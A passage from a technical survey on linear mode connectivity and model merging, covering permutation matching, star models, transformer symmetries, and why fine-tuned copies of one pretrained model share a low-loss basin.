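f(x) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂)

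and label a point positive if the output is at least zero. Whichever of the four orderings we choose for B, the network halfway between A and B mislabels a quarter of the square. With one ordering it accepts every point where x₁ is below x₂, and with the other three it accepts almost no points at all.

Reordering moves neurons within a layer, so it cannot move a test from one layer to another. A and B compute the same function on the whole square, so a barrier that remains after the best reordering does not prove that two networks behave differently. Ainsworth and colleagues call the restriction to solutions found by gradient descent a "load-bearing" part of the conjecture and say the connection between the training algorithm and linear connectivity remains unclear.

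### One reordering for each pair, or one for all

In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues separate two claims that discussions of the conjecture often run together. Under weak linear connectivity, every pair of networks A and B has its own reordering Q(A, B) of B that makes B linearly connected to A. Under strong linear connectivity, each network has one reordering Q′(A) that works with every partner at once. The strong claim implies the weak one, because we can set

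Q(A, B) = Q′(A)⁻¹ Q′(B)

Linear connectivity between every pair of networks does not imply strong connectivity, because separate matchings may disagree. Suppose neuron 1 of A matches neuron 1 of B, neuron 1 of B matches neuron 1 of C, and neuron 1 of C matches neuron 2 of A. Each pair may be linearly connected under its own matching, but no single way of ordering the neurons in the three networks agrees with all three matchings. Only strong connectivity would put all the networks in one basin, meaning a region joined by straight lines.

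Nearly all the evidence up to 2024 supported only the weak claim. Sharma and colleagues therefore matched two networks to an unrelated third and measured the barrier between the first two. This indirect matching lowered the barrier, and lowered it more in wider networks. They conjecture that strong connectivity holds if networks are wide enough.

They also found that a reordering that connects two finished networks lowers the barriers between their partly trained versions throughout training. This helps explain why weight matching fails early in training. The algorithm relies on large weights, which appear only later, so it can miss a good reordering that already exists.

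Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025) tested larger groups in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*. They found that methods designed for two networks can fail to bring several into the same approximately convex region. Their method, STE-MM, extends the straight-through estimator to several networks. After matching, the average of all the networks had nearly the same test loss as the originals, and the barriers between all pairs were small. The loss surface around the average also became flatter as they added networks. These results are direct evidence for strong connectivity within the groups tested, but the conjecture requires orderings that would also work with nearly every other solution training could find.

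### Is there a central solution?

Matching often leaves a barrier between networks of ordinary width. Kiss and colleagues report that the barrier remains large for ResNet-20 even at twice the standard width. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (Sonthalia, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) lists other conditions under which earlier experiments found barriers, including greater depth, harder datasets, high learning rates and training with Adam. The paper proposes a weaker conjecture for such cases.

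A star domain is a set with at least one point, called a star point, from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the set. The centre of a five-pointed star is such a point, although the line between two neighbouring tips runs outside the star. In a convex set, every point is a star point. The star domain conjecture states that sufficiently wide networks have a star model, a solution with almost no barrier to any other solution once the other's neurons are suitably reordered. Two straight segments through the star model would then connect any two suitably reordered solutions. The bent lines of Garipov and colleagues have the same shape, but each pair of networks needs its own bend point. Sonthalia and colleagues expect star models to appear at smaller widths than convexity requires.

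To look for a star model, Sonthalia and colleagues trained 50 ordinary networks and then a new one, θ. At the start of each epoch they matched the 50 networks to θ. At each training step they picked one of the 50 at random, computed the loss at a random point on the line from θ to that network, and updated only θ. They then measured the barriers between θ and five networks they had not used to train it. The table shows results for CIFAR-10.

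| Network | Barrier between two ordinary networks | Barrier from star model to a new network | Training loss, ordinary network | Training loss, star model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.383 | 0.078 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-18, trained with Adam | 1.368 | 0.335 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| VGG-11 | 0.515 | 0.131 | 0.003 | 0.022 |

The star models lower the barriers by a factor of four or five, and training them with more networks lowers the barriers further. But the loss on the lines is still far higher than at the ends. With a threshold of 0.01, for example, the lines from the first star model would leave the solution set, and the other two star models would not be solutions themselves.

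Sonthalia and colleagues also prove a theorem about two-layer linear networks with one input and weight vectors of length 1. As these networks get wider, the probability that a randomly chosen solution is a star model approaches 1. Nearly every solution is then a star model, which amounts to convexity, so the theorem does not show that star models exist where convexity fails.

### Lines between networks with unrelated neurons

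As Ito and colleagues found, very wide networks can be linearly connected without any reordering if one rescales the output scores. In their experiments with 16 to 32 times the standard width, the loss barrier after rescaling ranged from 0.013 for handwritten digits to 0.087 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The barrier is small because the two networks barely interfere with each other. Let W_A and W_B be the weights of the same layer in two networks, and let a_A and a_B be the responses that reach that layer in each. In the halfway network, the layer computes

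½(W_A + W_B) · ½(a_A + a_B) = ¼(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + W_A a_B + W_B a_A)

The last two terms are interference, where one network's weights act on the other's responses. Reciprocal orthogonality is the condition that both terms are zero in every layer after the first. The two networks then operate without interfering with each other, as long as applying ReLU to a weighted average of their summed inputs gives the same result as applying ReLU first and then averaging.

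Reordering can produce the same effect in narrower networks. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, choose a permutation P for each layer that makes

‖W_A P a_B‖² + ‖W_B Pᵀ a_A‖²

as small as possible on average over the inputs. Weight matching puts similar neurons in the same positions. This search instead puts each network's neurons where the other network's weights largely ignore them. Because the objective is quadratic in P, finding the best permutation is harder than a linear assignment problem. The algorithm therefore allows fractional permutations, improves them by solving a series of linear assignment problems, and rounds the result.

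The table compares test accuracy halfway between two separately trained networks. The last column shows results for the version of the search that uses neuron responses. A version that uses only the weights does about as well for VGG-11 and a few points worse for ResNet-20.

| Network | Dataset | Original networks | No reordering | Weight matching | Search for low interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
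| VGG-11, standard width | CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11, 2 times wider | CIFAR-100 | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-20, 32 times wider | CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

A standard-width VGG-11 therefore needs no extra neurons, although a low loss on the line still depends on rescaling the scores.

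The same search can combine networks that learned different tasks. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai trained one ResNet-20 on five CIFAR-10 classes and another on the other five. Each had five outputs, so every output of the combined network stood for one class from each set. They added the reordered weights instead of averaging them, which avoids shrinking the signal but means the combined network is not on the line between the two. It was 83.3% accurate on the test images of both sets, compared with 79.5% when they averaged the two networks' scores. Reordering by weight matching gave lower accuracy than no reordering.

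A low-loss line after reordering is therefore not proof that two networks have learned the same features.

### Networks whose neurons cannot trade places

If permutation symmetry causes the barriers, removing the symmetry before training should remove them too. Lim and colleagues designed such networks in 2024, and Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, analyse them alongside related designs. Each layer uses the weights

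W_eff = F + D ⊙ W

where ⊙ multiplies corresponding entries, W holds the trainable weights, and F and D are fixed parts of the architecture. In the design of Lim and colleagues, D switches off training for some of each neuron's weights, and F sets those weights to random constants. If every neuron in a layer has a different set of fixed weights, swapping two neurons no longer preserves the network's function.

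Separately trained networks of this kind can be linearly connected without matching, which supports the view that permutation symmetry causes much of the barrier between ordinary networks. But the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of symmetry, because all training runs share the same fixed weights, which also push each neuron toward particular functions.

Some other ways of breaking the symmetry leave the barriers in place. Bürgin and colleagues attribute this to approximate symmetries that remain on the data. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one connected only to input 1 and the other only to input 2. Their different connections mean they are not interchangeable in general, but if the two inputs are neighbouring pixels that always have the same brightness, both neurons can compute the same functions on every image the network receives. Training may then put a feature in either neuron,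 as in an ordinary network.

Bürgin and colleagues measure how strongly the data distinguish two neurons by comparing the sizes of the weights each would need to compute a given function. Suppose the first neuron reads input 1 and the second reads input 2, which is always a tenth as large. If the first neuron can detect a feature with a weight of 1, the second needs a weight of 10. Training tends to find small weights, so the feature will usually end up in the first neuron, whatever the random initialization. If the inputs were equal, both neurons would need a weight of 1, and the feature could end up in either. They call neurons identifiable when they take the same roles in every training run.

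A barrier between symmetry-broken networks is therefore weak evidence against the symmetry explanation. But researchers couldn't test the explanation if they could attribute every remaining barrier to a hidden approximate symmetry. Calculating the required weights avoids this problem because it lets researchers predict which designs should work without using the barriers themselves.

### Why transformers need more than reordering

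A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token and adds the output of every layer to it. These running lists are known as the residual stream. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, contain several heads that work side by side and add up their results. If the rows of X are the tokens' lists, one head computes

head(X) = softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d) · X W_V W_O

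where d is the size of the head and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much each token takes from the others.

Changing the order of the heads leaves their sum the same, just as reordering does for neurons in the feed-forward layers between attention layers. But a head has many more symmetries inside it, because the query and key matrices W_Q and W_K matter only through their product. For any invertible matrix M, the changes

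W_Q → W_Q M, W_K → W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ

cancel out. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, have the same freedom. For example, if W_Q and W_K both change sign, the head computes the same function. Halfway between the two versions, however, both matrices are zero and the head gives equal weight to every token. Putting the heads in a different order doesn't undo the change of sign.

The residual stream adds another symmetry. Its only nonlinear operation is normalization, which in its simplest form divides each token's list of numbers by its root-mean-square size. Rotating a list doesn't change its size, so we can rotate the whole stream without changing the network's output if every matrix that writes to the stream applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from it undoes it. Layer normalization also subtracts the mean, but neighbouring weights can absorb that step. Reordering the stream's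 numbers is a special case of rotation, if we count reflections as rotations. A stream of 512 numbers can rotate in 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 independent ways, so two training runs are unlikely to end with the same orientation.

The symmetries depend on how the model represents word order. Many language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that M then cancels only if it commutes with these rotations, so it can only rotate and scale pairs of coordinates. For a head of size 64, this cuts M's free parameters from 4,096 to 64. The freedom in W_V and W_O remains. Tran and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptional weight settings, these maps and the reorderings of heads are the only symmetries of such an attention layer.

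### Matching small transformers

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, match transformer B to transformer A in four steps:

1. Find the rotation of B's residual stream that brings its weights closest to A's, which a standard formula gives exactly.
2. Pair the heads by comparing the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which do not depend on M.
3. Pair the feed-forward neurons by weight matching.
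4. Average A and the transformed B in roughly equal proportions, compute the training loss of the average, and use gradient descent to adjust the rotation and the pairings.

None of these steps changes the function that B computes. Theus and colleagues tested the method on six-layer image classifiers with a residual stream of 256 numbers, and on a six-layer version of the language model GPT-2 with a stream of 512. The table shows the loss barriers between pairs of separately trained models.

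| Method | Image classifiers, CIFAR-10 | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| All steps, but only reordering the residual stream | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| All steps | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Reordering alone leaves a barrier even when the method learns from the loss, so the improvement comes from the rotation. Step 4 mostly makes small corrections to the rotation and hardly changes the pairings of heads and neurons. For the language models, the remaining barrier of 0.41 corresponds to a perplexity about 1.5 times as high as at the ends of the path.

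Tran and colleagues had less success with larger datasets. They took trained transformers, replaced some or all of the weights with new random ones, and retrained only those weights with different random seeds. After matching, the resulting models were linearly connected when they had replaced only the attention layers. When they had replaced the whole model, the models were connected on small datasets but not on ImageNet or three large text collections, even though they tried many orders of the attention heads.

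Tran and colleagues leave open the possibility that a low-loss line may still exist despite these failures. Nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a whole transformer or a general way to verify that a matching is the best possible. Their algorithm also chooses the matching from the weights alone, without the loss-based correction of step 4.

### Matching large pretrained models

In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) show how much the loss-based correction matters. They used published models, including pairs of large ImageNet classifiers. Weight matching left barriers of about 6.5 between these classifiers, nearly as high as without matching. Their method reduced the barrier to 0.66 for the largest pair, which has about 300 million weights per model.

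The method learns the invertible maps inside the heads as well as the rotation of the residual stream, and it transforms both models instead of one. Li and Shen prove that transforming both models can't produce a better line, because transforming one model can always produce an equivalent line. Yet transforming both lowered the barrier between two language models with 160 million weights from 0.27 to 0.18, so at least part of the earlier barrier came from the search rather than the models.

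The two language models in each pair in the table have the same architecture. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed.

| Models | Weights per model | Barrier without matching | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
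| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face test models | 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

The largest Pythia pair and the OLMo pair are about the same size but have different remaining barriers, so size alone does not determine the barrier. The two models from the AI company Hugging Face differ most clearly in their training data, which was the Pile for one and educational web pages for the other.

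These barriers are measured on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that Li and Shen also used to learn the transformations. This probably makes the lines look better than they are. The transformations can't change the outputs of the models at the ends, but they can adapt the models in between to Wikipedia text. For the largest Pythia pair, the rotation of the residual stream alone has about 8.4 million free parameters. Perplexity on the line between those two models is about 13 at both ends, falls to 9.7 a tenth of the way along, and rises to 15.7 in the middle. The convexity gap is therefore at least 0.47, more than twice the barrier.

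The matched and interpolated model also does worse on tests of other abilities. The original Pythia model with 1 billion weights correctly answers 83.9% of the science questions in SciQ and 71.0% of the questions in PIQA, a test of physical common sense on which guessing gives 50%. The interpolated model scores 64.4% and 56.4%. Li and Shen suggest that learning the transformations on more text might preserve these abilities better. For now, a low barrier on WikiText does not establish that the line stays inside the solution set for the models' pretraining data.

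The small image classifiers of Theus and colleagues, with roughly 3 million weights each, appear to be the largest separately trained transformers with a reported barrier of zero. Among large language models of its size, the pair of 6.9-billion-weight Pythia models comes closest to zero, with perplexity about 20% higher in the middle of the line between the two models than at the ends.

### What survives of the conjecture

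The conjecture is best supported for pairs of wide image classifiers. Joint matching of several networks suggests that the stronger claim of a single shared region may also hold for these networks. At ordinary widths, reordering neurons lowers barriers substantially, but many of the best results also require a correction that moves the interpolated networks off the straight line between the two solutions. For transformers, the conjecture remains plausible only in a broader form that allows any transformation that preserves the model's function, not just reorderings.

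This broader form is harder to refute, because every new family of symmetries adds more lines to search. Successful searches show only that particular solutions are connected. Most successes so far involve networks trained in similar ways on similar data, so they provide little evidence about solutions that ordinary training rarely reaches.

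## Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model

Networks trained from separate random starts usually need their neurons matched before the straight line between them has low loss, and many pairs still have a barrier after matching. Copies fine-tuned from one pretrained network often need no matching. Frankle and colleagues saw something similar when they copied a network partway through training, but their copies kept training on the same data, whereas fine-tuning uses new data.

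### Pretrained starts and random starts

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs and tested it on four new tasks. Three tasks cover the same 345 kinds of object, shown as photographs, clip art or quick drawings. The fourth is to diagnose five conditions from chest X-rays. For each task, they fine-tuned two copies of the pretrained network and trained two more networks from random weights, using 50,000 training images. They measured test performance and loss along the straight line between the weights of the two networks in each pair.

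The lines between fine-tuned copies had no barrier, and some networks along them did slightly better than either endpoint. Networks trained from random weights had clear barriers between them, which were only slightly smaller when both networks started from the same random weights. A shared starting point is therefore not enough to remove the barrier. Pretraining probably helps because it takes the network past the unstable early phase of training. The sibling experiments showed that small random differences in that phase are enough to separate two copies.

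The low-loss region also included copies fine-tuned on different tasks. Because the object categories are the same, a network fine-tuned on clip art can also label photographs. On the line between two copies fine-tuned on different kinds of picture, accuracy rose in the middle. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that all these copies share one basin, meaning a convex region where the loss is nearly constant and beyond which it rises. When they extended the lines past the copies, they found that both copies were close to the edge of this basin.

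### Why the line stays flat

Fine-tuned copies end up closer together in parameter space than networks trained from random weights. The table gives the distance between the two networks in each pair.

| Target images | Fine-tuned copies | Networks trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

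The barrier is at most MD²/8, where D is the distance between the two networks and −M is a lower limit on the curvature along the line joining them. If M stays the same, the shorter distance between fine-tuned copies makes this bound 21 times smaller for clip art but only 39% smaller for the X-rays. Yet of the two X-ray pairs, only the one trained from random weights has a barrier, so distance cannot be the whole explanation.

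The outputs of a network also change almost linearly as long as its weights stay near the pretrained ones. Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights and τ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. If τ is small enough,

f(θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jτ

where J records how fast each output changes with each weight at θ₀. Because the right side is linear in τ, averaging the weights of two fine-tuned copies averages their outputs:

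f((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) ≈ (1 − α)f(θ_A) + αf(θ_B)

If the loss is convex in the outputs, the loss on the line is then at most about the weighted average of the losses at its ends, so there is almost no barrier. The same convexity argument applied to the path through idle neurons, but that path required half the neurons to be spare, whereas here both changes only need to be small.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, tested how closely averaging weights resembles averaging outputs. They fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, to classify ImageNet photographs. A formula derived for outputs that are nearly linear in the weights tracked the difference in loss between the two kinds of average, once they left out copies trained at the highest learning rate, which had moved far from the pretrained weights. For language models, *Linearization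 Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation when fine-tuning keeps the weights close to their starting point.

Such approximations can fail further out. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, trained a network on one task, then trained one copy on a second task alone and another on both tasks together. The first task's loss stayed low on the line from the original network to the copy trained on both tasks, but rose on the line to the copy trained only on the second. With longer training, both copies initially moved in directions of low curvature, yet the one trained only on the second task still forgot the first, so the curvature must have changed along the way. The rise in loss reflects forgetting rather than a barrier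 between two solutions, since the copy trained only on the second task no longer solves the first.

Fine-tuned copies also keep using the pretrained network's features and keep them in the same neurons. If neuron 40 of the pretrained network responds to fur, it probably still does so in both copies, so averaging the copies does not mix unrelated neurons. Neyshabur and colleagues compared features using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the order of the neurons. For the X-ray networks, after the first group of layers, the score was 0.82 between fine-tuned copies and 0.009 between networks trained from random weights. This could explain why the X-ray pairs behave so differently at similar distances.

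Fine-tuned language models rely heavily on features learned in pretraining. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, studied 18 models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. They split the addition's contribution into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. On 17 tasks, the constant part alone preserved 85% of the gain from fine-tuning. They then trained only one constant vector per layer, which raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. Because these vectors are the same for every input, the pretrained model must already compute whatever distinguishes one input from another. The constant part preserved only 74% of the gain when the task was an arbitrary code that the model could not have known.

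### Averaging fine-tuned models

If the loss is flat along the line between fine-tuned copies, their average is a working network, and it can be better than any of them. Wortsman and colleagues called such averages model soups. They fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP on ImageNet with varied training settings and compared two ways of averaging them. A uniform soup averages all the copies. To make a greedy soup, they started with the copy that was most accurate on held-out images, tried adding the others in order of accuracy, and kept each one only if the average did not get worse, which left five of the 72 in the soup.

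| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Best single copy | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best single copy | 79.89% | 43.87% |

One of the shifted test sets consists of sketches. A greedy soup of a larger model reached 90.94% on ImageNet, just above the previous record of 90.88%. On four text tasks, the gains for two smaller language models ranged from 0 to 1.4 points.

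Combining the weights of several models without further training is now called merging. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes it as a mainstream part of language-model development. Some developers merge checkpoints from a single training run. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the released base model is a weighted average of the last six pretraining checkpoints, saved about 1.6 billion tokens apart, and this average was consistently better than any one of them. But *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports only small gains from similar averages, and the model's developers kept the unmerged checkpoint.

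Other merges combine different skills. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, tested models on the straight line between two published versions of the language model Qwen3-4B, one that answers briefly and one that reasons at length. On five mathematics benchmarks, the brief version averaged 78.4% accuracy and the reasoning version averaged 88.2%. A model 70% of the way to the reasoning version averaged 89.9% and wrote about a quarter less text than the reasoning version.

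Yang and colleagues also restate the 2020 finding as a theorem, the "Same-Basin Property". Their proof assumes that the basin is roughly convex, which comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a convex region contains the line between any two of its points. As further evidence, they report that the weights of the two versions have a cosine similarity above 0.99. The versions could still differ by up to 14% of the length of their weight vectors, and cosine similarity does not measure how this difference affects the loss. The smooth change in accuracy is better evidence, but it concerns one family of models. In experiments, fine-tuned copies usually share a basin, but there are exceptions, and *Task Vector Descent* (2026) likewise cautions that this is not guaranteed for arbitrary fine-tuned models.

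A merge of models trained on different tasks can also fail without any barrier. A barrier is measured relative to the two original networks' losses on the same data, and a mathematics model may already do poorly on coding before it is merged. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) reports that some combinations of tasks fail badly under every merging method tried, even though all the models come from the same base. These failures correlate strongly with incompatible internal representations and hardly at all with conflicting weight changes. *Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found that models merge better when they are fine-tuned on material the base model had already learned. But *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that success also depends on the merging method and the other task,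 so it is not a fixed property of a model.

### Learning rate and length of fine-tuning

Fine-tuned copies can leave the shared region when the learning rate is high. Wortsman and colleagues found error barriers between some of their CLIP copies, mainly those trained at high learning rates. The greedy recipe left these copies out because they were also less accurate, so its success shows only that a well-chosen subset of copies can be averaged. In Neyshabur and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning generally worked better at the lower of two learning rates and failed to converge on X-rays at the higher one. The flat lines between copies are therefore partly due to the low learning rates that give the best fine-tuned networks.

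The effect of longer fine-tuning is less clear. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 3.5 models with up to 4 billion weights on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. They trained for up to five times as long as it took to reach the lowest validation loss. The average barrier between the fine-tuned models grew throughout but stayed below 0.35. If the loss is an average per token, a rise of 0.35 makes perplexity about 1.4 times as high, so the loss is not flat along the line between the models. The figure may overstate the barrier, because they subtract the plain average of the losses at the two ends, and models fine-tuned on different subjects probably have unequal losses on the same text.

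Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that LoRA's restricted updates keep the specialists within the pretrained basin, but they did not test this by comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. The merged models' accuracy depended heavily on the merging method. With simple averaging, accuracy fell by 14 to 23 percentage points by the end of the longest training. With TIES, which discards small changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should go up or down, accuracy was highest when the specialists had trained past the point where each performed best on its own.

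*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite pattern with full fine-tuning. The team merged eight image classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP and, separately, seven fine-tuned copies of the language model T5. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the individual T5 models improved from 78.2% to 81.9%, but TIES merges of them lost 4.5 points. Simple averages did not get worse, although they were less accurate overall than the other merges. Horoi and colleagues attribute the losses to merging erasing a small number of difficult examples that the individual models memorize late in training.

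Merging accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring a barrier. The same specialists can merge well or badly depending on the method, and several methods produce models that are not on a line between the specialists.

### Do different training methods lead to separate basins?

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, asked whether the training method matters when the starting model and the source of the data are the same. They had a stronger model write several solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and used these solutions to train copies of Qwen3-4B with LoRA. Four of their methods matter here:

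- SFT (supervised fine-tuning) imitates all the solutions.
- RIFT also imitates them, but weights each one according to whether its answer is correct.
- Offline GRPO weights each solution by how its reward compares with the average for the same problem.
- DPO uses pairs of solutions and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

They then moved in a straight line between the trained copies and measured the loss on the correct final answer to school mathematics problems.

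| Line | Loss at the start | Loss at the end | Loss in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT to offline GRPO | 2.06 | 4.93 | Rises steadily |
| Offline GRPO to RIFT | 4.93 | 2.25 | Falls steadily |
| RIFT to DPO | 2.25 | 8.64 | 3.82, then 7.06 |

Nikolich and colleagues place SFT, offline GRPO and RIFT in one basin, and describe a "sharp non-monotonic barrier" between RIFT and DPO, past the midpoint. But the losses they print for that line only rise, and they do not state where on the line they measured the two intermediate values. If they measured them at the midpoint and three quarters of the way to DPO, the weighted averages of the end losses at those points are 5.45 and 7.04. The measured loss is then well below the average at the midpoint and, at 7.06, only 0.02 above it at three quarters, which is practically no barrier. If they measured the 7.06 nearer the midpoint, the barrier would be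 larger, up to about 1.6.

The loss along the line is still not convex. With the same positions, the loss three quarters of the way to the DPO end is 0.83 above the average of the losses at the midpoint and the DPO end, so the convexity gap is at least 0.83. This sharp bend does not by itself separate two basins in the straight-line sense.

The loss is also a doubtful measure here because it scores the bare answer immediately after the question, before the model has written any reasoning. The DPO model normally writes much longer solutions than the SFT model, with a median of 5,100 characters on correctly solved competition problems compared with 1,100, so it gives a bare answer a low probability. Nikolich and colleagues acknowledge this effect but maintain that interpolation "destroys the solution". Yet the DPO model, which has by far the highest loss, solves 93.5% of the school problems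 when it can write out its reasoning, compared with 87% to 88% for the others. Testing the accuracy of the models along the line would be more informative.

DPO also changed the weights about a thirteenth as much as the other methods. It used a tenth of their learning rate and trained on about 1,800 pairs instead of 75,000 solutions. The line from RIFT to DPO is therefore almost the same as the line from RIFT to the original model, which solves 94.0% of the school problems. The high loss at the DPO end may be due more to the original model's tendency to reason before answering than to DPO.

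A large angle between two updates does not show that they lead to separate basins. Nikolich and colleagues conclude that online GRPO, which learns from solutions the model generates during training, leaves the basin of SFT, on the evidence that its update is nearly perpendicular to SFT's. But in their own experiments, SFT runs with two different random seeds also produced nearly perpendicular updates at the lowest learning rate, with a cosine similarity of 0.07, and the loss midway between models from the two seeds was only 0.004 higher.

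### Random steps around a language model

Other experiments measure how far a language model's weights can move before its abilities decline. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and tested their knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Scores barely changed until the noise reached a certain size, then collapsed. This stable region was wider in larger models. But when the weights moved in the worst direction an optimizer could find, all the abilities collapsed at the smallest step tested.

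This is another sense of "basin", a region around one model in which the model still gets the same benchmark questions right. The sharp edges appear when an answer counts as either right or wrong, but the surface was smooth when Chen and colleagues scored the probability of the right answer instead. Fine-tuning directions are not random. After fine-tuning on a general set of instructions that differed from the original training data, the stable region was narrower in the direction of the change than in random directions. A wide region around the pretrained model is therefore encouraging for merging, but it does not establish that the loss stays low along the line between two fine-tuned models.

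In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) found more variety near the pretrained weights. They tested hundreds of small random changes to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. In the larger models, a larger share of the changes improved performance on a given task. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt others. This need not contradict the flat region, since Chen and colleagues plotted typical directions, while Gan and Isola looked for the best of many. They also picked the 50 best of several thousand random changes and had the resulting models vote. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, although part of the gain came from better formatting of the answers.

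It is less clear that the neighbouring models have different skills. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) left the weights alone and added random constants to the model's output scores. With the same kind of selection and voting, this worked as well as or better than changing all the weights for most reasoning tasks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing among varied answers.

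### A flat line and different behaviour

Fine-tuned copies with almost the same accuracy on familiar data can differ in accuracy on unfamiliar data. The two best CLIP copies that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned are half a percentage point apart on ImageNet but four points apart on the shifted test sets.

Fine-tuned copies with no barrier between them make different mistakes, even on familiar kinds of data. In the clip-art experiment of Neyshabur and colleagues, about 16% of each copy's errors were on images that the other copy classified correctly. For networks trained from random weights, which have a barrier between them, the share was about 13%. The fine-tuned copies made fewer errors in total, but by this measure their errors were no more alike than those of the networks trained from random weights.

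The merging method can also affect the merged model's behaviour. Kozodoi and colleagues merged five specialist models with 4 billion weights each, all trained for three times as long as the duration selected using validation loss. The model made by simple averaging refused 17% of harmful requests, while the one made by TIES merging refused 68.5%.

Under the linear approximation, two fine-tuned copies can behave differently even when the loss is flat along the straight line between them. Suppose a pretrained network has detectors for both cows and grass, and every fine-tuning picture of a cow also contains grass. Fine-tuning can then strengthen the connection from either detector to the label "cow". As long as the weights change only slightly, the network behaves like the adding-up model of cows and grass, in which a straight line of solutions joins the intended solution to the loophole solution.

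Real fine-tuned models that rely on different cues may not stay close enough for this approximation to hold. The text classifiers of Juneja and colleagues all came from one pretrained model, but they fell into separate clusters.

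## Networks that fit the same data by different cues

Two solutions can be joined by a low-loss line and still use different inputs. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the right answer is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. The solution (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0) uses only x₁, and (0, 1) uses only x₂. Every point (1 − t, t) on the line between them fits the training data perfectly, as in the earlier model of cows and grass.

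Now test these models on an example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The right answer is still x₁, which is 1. The model at (1 − t, t) outputs 1 − 2t, so its squared error is

(1 − 2t − 1)² = 4t²

The error is 0 at t = 0, 1 at t = ½ and 4 at t = 1. This example has no barrier either, because the error at the midpoint is lower than 2, the average of the errors at the two ends. One has to compare the errors themselves to find out which input a model uses.

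### A definition based on what a network ignores

Lubana and colleagues turn this kind of test into a definition. They assume that several independent factors, such as the shape of the object and the background, produce each image. Changing one factor while keeping the others and the label gives a counterfactual image. A network θ is invariant to factor i if setting that factor to random values leaves its average loss unchanged:

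L(θ; original data) = average over a of L(θ; data with factor i set to a)

Two networks are mechanistically similar if their predictions are invariant to the same attributes of the input. "Mechanism" here means the attributes that affect the predictions, so two networks that detect shapes by quite different internal computations still count as similar.

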